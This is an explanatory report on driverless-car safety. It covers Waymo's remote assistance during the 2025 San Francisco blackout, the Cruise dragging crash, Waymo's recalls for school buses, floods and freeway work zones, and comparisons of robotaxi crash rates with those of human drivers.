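A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its centres in the Philippines. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a car is waiting safely for an answer that takes several seconds. The report's complaint about driving licences is more relevant. About half of Waymo's agents hold a Philippine licence instead of an American one, and a correct answer about a school bus depends on knowing American law. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules.

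Every company refused to disclose how often its staff help its cars. Motional disclosed only a breakdown of requests for help, in which the share concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing such obstacles, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but gives no figure. It also withheld its account of any crashes to which remote assistance contributed, while Motional says it has had none.

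Waymo also keeps its ratio of staff to cars confidential, but other figures allow a rough estimate. In February, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent (Waymo, 2026). The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. Nobody could continuously supervise 43 cars. But if each request took an agent 10 seconds, 70 agents who were never idle could answer about one request per mile driven, so the staffing figures don't show that requests are rare.

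### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

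For the first few hours Waymo noticed no serious trouble, though it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. While they waited, some cars stood at junctions in traffic that was already badly congested. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the remaining cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

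Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers.

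Both SFCTA, the city's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure seems to count stops rather than cars, since 829 cars stopped about twice each. Waymo had at first claimed the stoppage figures were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered its silence. The regulator also asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations, and the company declined to provide them to the city's supervisors at a hearing in March.

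According to SFCTA, Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, KQED reports. Firefighters can phone Waymo to have a car moved, but they can't always get through, and the remote staff can't always move it.

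### Why the queue grew

An agent could quickly solve the small problem each car had, but hundreds of cars had it at once, and that caused the trouble. Suppose that 800 cars each ask one question an hour, at unrelated times, and each question occupies an agent for 30 seconds. On average, 6.7 agents are busy. If the company has 15 on duty, the standard formula for call centres predicts that only about one question in 250 will have to wait.

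Now suppose that the traffic lights fail. Each car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, so it asks a question after every 10 minutes of driving. The company would need 40 agents to keep up. Its 15 agents can answer 30 questions a minute, and the queue grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the flow of new questions down to that rate. If a car waits $R$ minutes for each answer, it asks a question every $10 + R$ minutes, so

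$$\frac{800}{10+R} = 30, \qquad R \approx 16.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

About 500 of the 800 cars would be stopped at any moment, each waiting for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. On real roads, they would also block other cars, which might then send questions too.

The 15 agents were more than enough as long as the cars needed help independently, because when one car needed help, most of the others usually did not. In a blackout, many cars need help at once. Growth can make this problem worse, because random peaks and lulls in demand cancel out better in a larger fleet. With 100 times as many cars, the company could meet ordinary demand with only about 10 per cent more agents than the average need, whereas the smaller fleet requires more than twice the average. If the company staffed the larger fleet at that level, it would have far less spare capacity for an event that affected every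 car. Sharing agents between cities helps if only one city loses power.

In the example, doubling the staff to 30 would cut the wait to about three minutes. Having the cars ask fewer questions works better. If they asked at only one in 25 dark signals, eight agents would be enough on average, and the original 15 could keep up.

### Outside analysis and Waymo's repair

Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested three possible causes: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that cellular networks had failed, which would fit the first explanation. Waymo later blamed the volume of requests, which fits the third. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking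 others. A system that handles each request separately may free a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still waiting.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars did behave largely as Waymo intended, but Waymo had also designed the rule that made them request help. Waymo says the rule dates from its early deployment, when caution had few drawbacks, and had worked in smaller outages. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, defended the company's performance.

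Waymo's fix mostly reduces the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars are prepared for dark signals there and send fewer requests when crossing those intersections. An automatic alert also warns the company when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. At the hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and the training of its hotline staff, but it would not say how many staff it had added. A California law due to take effect on 1 July 2026 will require companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

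The regulator later asked Waymo how it protects passengers and the public during major disruptions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo described its incident teams and procedures, and that on 14 August the regulator approved its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block its trams. The regulator's staff ruled the protest outside the scope of their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on the road. The approval therefore isn't evidence that the repair would work in another blackout.

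An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could damage roads as well as traffic lights. A message telling the cars that the power is off would cover only part of the problem, and the earthquake could also cut the connection that carries it. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, reduces the number of cars available to customers when its remote staff become too busy. This precaution doesn't depend on why the cars need help, though it would do little for those already stuck in traffic.

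### The Cruise crash

Two years before the stopped cars caused trouble in San Francisco, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, did much more harm there by moving.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

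The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024). According to Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the second error mattered because the software classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over out of traffic. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was.

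Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet while pulling over, but it stopped after 20 because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. Remote assistance was too slow to help. The car sent a short video to Cruise's remote centre after the impact, but one agent later recalled that the car was already pulling over when they saw the scene.

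These details come largely from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and reviewed about 205,000 documents, but it did not interview regulators or assess whether Cruise's cars were safe in general. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains little about General Motors' part. The report was still highly critical of Cruise. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it when they briefed regulators. They relied on a video to show the dragging, and the firm concluded that connection problems had probably interrupted it in three of the meetings.

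California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA's summary, Cruise said a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same crash. The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but the car must still classify the next unusual collision correctly to respond correctly.

### When to stay and when to move

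Pulling over would have helped in the blackout, and staying still would have helped after the Cruise crash. A simple calculation shows why neither can be a universal rule. Let $S$ be the expected harm from staying in the lane, $D$ the harm from driving over or dragging a person, and $p$ the probability that somebody is under the car or in its way. If moving carries no other risk, the car should pull over only if

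$$pD < S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{S}{D}.$$

On a quiet city street, a stopped car might do little more than delay traffic. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as that delay, the car should move only if it is at least 99.99 per cent certain that it won't drag anyone. A car that has just hit a person and can't find them is far less certain than that. In a fast motorway lane at night, where another vehicle might hit the stopped car, staying put could be a twentieth as harmful as dragging someone, and 95 per cent certainty would be enough. Both ratios are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on the road.

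The car has to estimate these quantities with the same software that failed to interpret the scene. Cruise's car had lost track of the woman, so it could have calculated a very low $p$ and pulled over anyway. An independent way to detect a person under the car would help, as would a rule to stay stopped after any collision the software can't interpret, unless the place is clearly dangerous.

In a blackout, $S$ also depends on how many other cars have stopped. One taxi at a dark signal may delay a few drivers, but dozens can trap an ambulance. A single car's sensors cannot detect how many others have stopped across the fleet, so somebody has to watch the whole fleet and change what the cars do. Waymo did that by suspending its service about an hour after the requests surged.

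## Which situations have defeated driverless cars, and did the repairs hold?

A company can end an emergency like the San Francisco blackout by taking its cars off the road, but it has to fix the problem before sending them back. If the fix covers only the recorded cases, the failure can return in a slightly different form. This has happened several times in the past few years, mostly with hazards described in any driving manual.

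### Two early crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The human operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. When the software finally calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed hard braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent needless stops after false alarms.

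Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and made it account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber agreed to sell the project to Aurora in 2020 without having launched a driverless service, so the repairs never had a serious test in traffic.

The other early case involved cars with nobody at the wheel. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle, partly in a traffic lane and partly in the central turning lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. The company updated its cars and issued a recall, one of several that Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis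 recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists. None of the later recalls described below concerns a towed vehicle, which is mild evidence that the repair held, but pickups towed at such an angle are rare, so the cars may not have met another.

Waymo's cases from 2025 and 2026 are better documented, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in the United States must file a recall report with NHTSA. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means a software update. The report counts every car with the affected software, including those that never showed the defect. That count has risen as the fleet has grown, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 cars for each of the two latest recalls.

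| Recall | Problem | Cars covered | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final repair still in development at filing |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Freeway work zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
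| 26E086, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; repair in development |
| 26E087, November 2026 | Officers directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

### Stopped school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since the cars were driving 2 million miles a week. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's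 *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos in which a taxi crosses a double yellow line at least three times.

Waymo's software had recognised the school buses. The company's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), explains that its cars have a feature to keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and between 5 and 17 November they updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

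KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the fault it fixed can't explain every case. Atlanta's schools counted their six cases from May onwards, and the faulty software was not released until August. Waymo's engineers had also been investigating an increase in these cases, which implies that some were already happening. The repair removed the cause of the increase but not any older causes.

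The cars continued to pass buses. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a taxi slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus. By then Austin's count of such incidents had risen to at least 22.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, a Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and drove past the extended stop arms only after the agent's reply. The agent worked in Michigan, so the complaint that Waymo's agents in the Philippines lack American licences doesn't apply. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the taxi.

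The November repair could not have prevented this, because it corrected a conflict between two goals. In January the software could not determine whether the lights were on, and the person it sent the question to answered incorrectly. Waymo had also been working with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests that reading the lights was a separate problem.

Another Waymo taxi passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received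 no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, when buses run. The January incident happened at 7:55 am, so the pause would have prevented it without anyone having to diagnose the software.

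### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in.

An alarm for unfamiliar scenes would have added little, because the software had already identified the danger. The car also slowed down, as Marron and colleagues recommend for confusing situations. But slowing down in front of deep water only delays the car's loss of control unless it then stops.

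Waymo's filing gives no cause for the decision. The planner may have weighed the danger of the water against the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road. If so, its compromise between stopping and continuing did not avoid either danger.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits mean the cars meet fewer floods, but they don't change what a car does when it meets one. In May NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy. The same month Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits had apparently not been enough. They covered faster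 roads when the risk was higher, and they depended on predicting where water would collect.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its taxis in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned work zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced measures to make its cars respond better to closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

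NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the robotaxis' entries into freeway construction zones to failing to recognise the zone, "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards over it, or both. One passenger's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade told CBS News that lanes were merging and cars were crowding in around his taxi before it sped through the construction zone with police chasing it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

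After the May entries, Waymo stopped freeway trips again. Its new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help in work zones. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

Waymo taxis had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from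 the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". It noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrective measures taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these autumn incidents. The incidents don't prove that the June repair had no effect. The June filing lists 13 entries and the November filing lists 11 incidents, over periods of about the same length, but the fleet had grown and was using freeways in more cities. Without the number of work zones the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate went up or down.

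The summer is equally hard to interpret. Even if there were no entries between 25 June and 1 October, that would not show that the repair was working. The first entry in Waymo's June filing came five months after freeway service began, so three months can pass without an entry even when nothing has been repaired.

Several of these incidents, including the one with the towed pickup, involved more than one car on the same day. Cars with identical software are likely to misread the same road closure in the same way until somebody intervenes, whereas when a human driver misreads one, the next driver may well read it correctly.

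Driverless cars have failed at roadworks outside the United States too. In August 2025 a taxi from Apollo Go, the driverless service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. Press reports said the passenger was unhurt. Without a technical account of what the software detected, we cannot tell whether the car failed to detect the edge of the pit or misjudged it.

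Waymo accounts for most of the reported failures partly because it has the leading American fleet and has to publish its recalls. A smaller company may have fewer reported failures only because it has driven less. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin.

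### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid an officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of recall 26E087 on the car site AutoSpies.

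The car had detected the officer's signal to stop and obeyed it, but it no longer followed the instruction once the officer disappeared from view. The current view was not enough to decide what to do. When the road is empty and no officer is in sight, the car should wait if an officer has just signalled stop, but otherwise it may be able to go. The software therefore has to store the instruction as part of its description of the scene.

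The car also needs a rule for when the officer's instruction ends. If it ends once the car has lost sight of the officer for five seconds, a long lorry crossing slowly could block the view for that long and cause the same crash again. If it lasts until the officer gives a new signal, the car will keep waiting after the officer has left. A better rule would have the car check other evidence, such as whether traffic from its own direction has started to move, but other drivers can be wrong too.

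Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to know whether this repair will hold.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan lists variants that the cars could meet next. The person directing traffic might not be a police officer, or an officer might send the car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The second is a practical problem for Waymo's cars because an officer at a diversion is unlikely to know about the freeway suspension.

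### How many of these situations were unforeseen?

A situation was strictly unanticipated only if the designers had not prepared for it. Companies don't publish their lists of rules and tests, so some of these classifications are inferences from what the cars did.

| Case | Had the designers prepared for it? | What was different this time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | No, although people often cross outside crosswalks | She was pushing a bicycle |
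| Towed pickup | Probably not for this combination | It travelled at an angle to the tow truck |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | New predictions indicated that the car was in the way |
| School bus, January 2026 | Yes | A remote agent gave the wrong answer |
| Flooded road | Yes | The road was fast, so stopping carried its own risk |
| Freeway work zones | Yes | Signs, cones and surrounding traffic varied |
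| Police holding back traffic | Unclear | Moving police cars closed the road without cones or signs |
| Officer's signal | Yes | Traffic hid the officer |

The towed pickup is the clearest example of a situation that designers could hardly have been expected to foresee. The Tempe crash also meets the strict definition, since Uber's design left out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, but anyone who has driven in a city would know to expect them. Harel and colleagues included police hand signals in a list of hard cases published in 2020, six years before a Waymo taxi failed to handle the officer's signal.

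The police manoeuvre on the San Francisco freeway is harder to classify. In a "traffic break", patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear debris or protect an accident scene further on. Hogan had never heard of one when he moved to California. The first one he met confused him, but he knew enough about police cars in general to slow down and stay behind them. Waymo's designers could have learned of the practice from any highway patrol officer, though it isn't public whether they had prepared for it. Either way, a general rule never to overtake a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights flashing would have been enough.

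Most of these failures began with a hazard the designers knew about. The cars either had trouble recognising it in a new form or recognised it and gave it too little weight. The flooded road is the clearest example, because the car detected the water. Better detectors for unknown objects would have prevented few of these incidents.

The record probably understates the share of truly unanticipated situations. Regulators tend to act when they see a pattern, and a single freak event doesn't form one. Some of these events also do no more than confuse a passenger and delay the trip. Familiar hazards come up often enough for people to film them and count the failures. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a case involving a very familiar hazard, a child near a school. A Waymo taxi struck the child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

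### Why a repair can miss the next variant

Engineers usually start a repair from a recording of the failure. They change the software, replay the recording, and check that the car now does the right thing. This check can miss problems, as a simplified planner shows.

Suppose the planner gives every option a penalty and chooses the one with the lowest. A lorry is merging into the car's lane. Staying in the lane has a penalty of 6 because the lorry is close, and driving between the cones into the work zone in the next lane has a penalty of 5, so the car enters the work zone. Engineers then raise the penalty for crossing a line of cones to 10, and in the replay the car stays in its lane.

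This repair works when the software recognises the cones and the other danger scores less than 10. If the lorry comes closer and the penalty for staying rises to 12, the car enters the work zone again. It may also enter if barrels, a flashing arrow or a row of police cars mark the closure, because the higher penalty applies only to cones. The engineers could make the penalty unlimited, but then the car could never obey a worker who waves it through the cones.

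Waymo's June update was broader than this because it changed recognition, weighting and speed together, but the autumn incidents show that it was still not broad enough. The filing had described cars entering past ramp signs and between cones, whereas the taxi on 6 November encountered a closure formed by moving police cars.

A single kind of failure can also have several causes. Suppose a fleet passes ten stopped school buses a month, seven because of a fault in its priorities and three because it misreads the lights. Correcting the priorities cuts the total by 70 per cent, a large improvement, but the other three failures continue every month and look the same from outside as the ones the company fixed. Waymo's claim that its cars improved after November 2025 is therefore compatible with the Austin videos. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall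 "failed to fully address the issue".

Software updates can also create failures. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses, but the fault with school buses appeared only after the company changed its predictions. Both the feature and the change were reasonable by themselves. To catch such a fault before release, engineers would have to retest every earlier ability after each update, including combinations that had never caused trouble.

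### Waymo's defence of its recalls

Waymo regards the recalls as evidence that its safety process works. It called the November filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it expands to more complex driving, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Peña said similarly of the school buses that high standards include recognising when the cars should behave better.

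On 22 September 2025, Waymo's own monitoring found the first bus incident that the company later traced to its August release, although nobody had issued a citation. Waymo updated its whole fleet within 13 days of first releasing the repair. It restricted driving near floods on the day of the San Antonio incident. A company that hid its failures would have fewer recalls, so the number of recalls alone is a poor measure of how safe the cars are.

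The defence is weaker on whether the repairs last. Waymo limited freeway driving in April, allowed it again, stopped it in May, resumed it in June and stopped it again in November, after California intervened. Waymo itself judged the cars ready before each return, and after the first two returns, cars entered closed lanes again. Regulators also needed videos from television stations, school buses and passers-by to see how often some of the failures occurred.

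Hogan is more optimistic, and expects the cars to learn the social side of driving "recall by recall", as people learn it from experience. He may be right that they will improve. But he handled the traffic break safely the first time, which shows why people need fewer corrections.

California's freeway ban on Waymo will stay until the company demonstrates that its corrections work. The department says it will look at how the cars respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo can collect evidence in the meantime because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Replays of the November incidents would be the easiest evidence to produce but the least informative. A stronger test would use closures that the engineers had not seen while writing the repair, as Fail2Drive does by keeping its altered routes out of training.

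## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Recalls show how driverless cars go wrong, but not whether human drivers would have done less harm on the same streets. Crash rates can help with that comparison. They cover every injury over a known distance, whatever the cause, so they include harm from situations nobody anticipated.

It also sets an upper limit on that harm. Suppose that a driverless fleet has 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Unanticipated situations can't have caused more than 18. But this limit leaves a lot of room. If surprises cause 2 of the 100 human crashes, and the driverless cars have a tenth as many ordinary crashes but five times as many from surprises, their total is

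$$0.1 \times 98 + 5 \times 2 = 19.8,$$

which is still 80 per cent below the human total. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that surprises have done little harm overall, but weak evidence that the cars handle them as well as people do.

### Building a human benchmark

The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and the mileage from Waymo. For human drivers, they used police crash records and state estimates of miles travelled, limited to the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same areas. The comparison excluded freeways.

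Streets within a city also differ, so the benchmark has to reflect where the taxis go. If $r_j$ is the human crash rate in area $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, the adjusted benchmark is

$$r = \sum_j w_j r_j.$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they drive a tenth of their miles in the centre, they average 2.4. A driverless taxi company that drives half its miles in the centre should be compared with the 4 that human drivers would average with the same split.

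NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the researchers divide the police figure for these crashes by 0.68. They don't correct the figures for serious injuries. They also leave the airbag figures uncorrected, because there is no good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported.

The last adjustment is to count crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers, rather than crashes, because a company's records cover its own vehicles. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing a taxi fleet's record with the number of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

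With these adjustments, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with injuries were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers, although the rarest types may have had too few crashes to detect a moderate increase.

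### The record through June 2026

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published differences and percentages imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had. Crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82 per cent less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent, with about 3 compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

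The improvement varies by type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The overall result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. Without the correction for unreported injury crashes, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Luck could easily have kept the count of serious crashes down to three, but even allowing for that, the reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85 per cent. Waymo records the severity of an injury as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. If ten such cases all turned out to be serious, there would be 13 serious crashes instead of 3,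 still 78 per cent below the human figure.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates it uses are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. An error in the human rate for San Francisco would change the result there a good deal.

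The totals are also cumulative, so a change in the cars affects them slowly. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles, through March. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the next three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 79 per cent.

Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, while its data page reports 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. Each injury crash hurts at least one person, but 841 is an estimate that depends on the benchmark, and the people who avoided injury can't be identified or counted.

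### An independent count

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal reports on driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read each company's description of a crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, rather than correcting the human figures upwards. For example, they counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not just because someone complained of pain and left the scene.

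In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads passed this test. Of those that passed, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. Chance variation in a count of 64 could move that figure by about 8 percentage points either way. The method may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

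Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco shows a much larger reduction, partly because it counts crashes with injuries and covers later years. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries across all four cities, which is almost the same as Waymo's figure.

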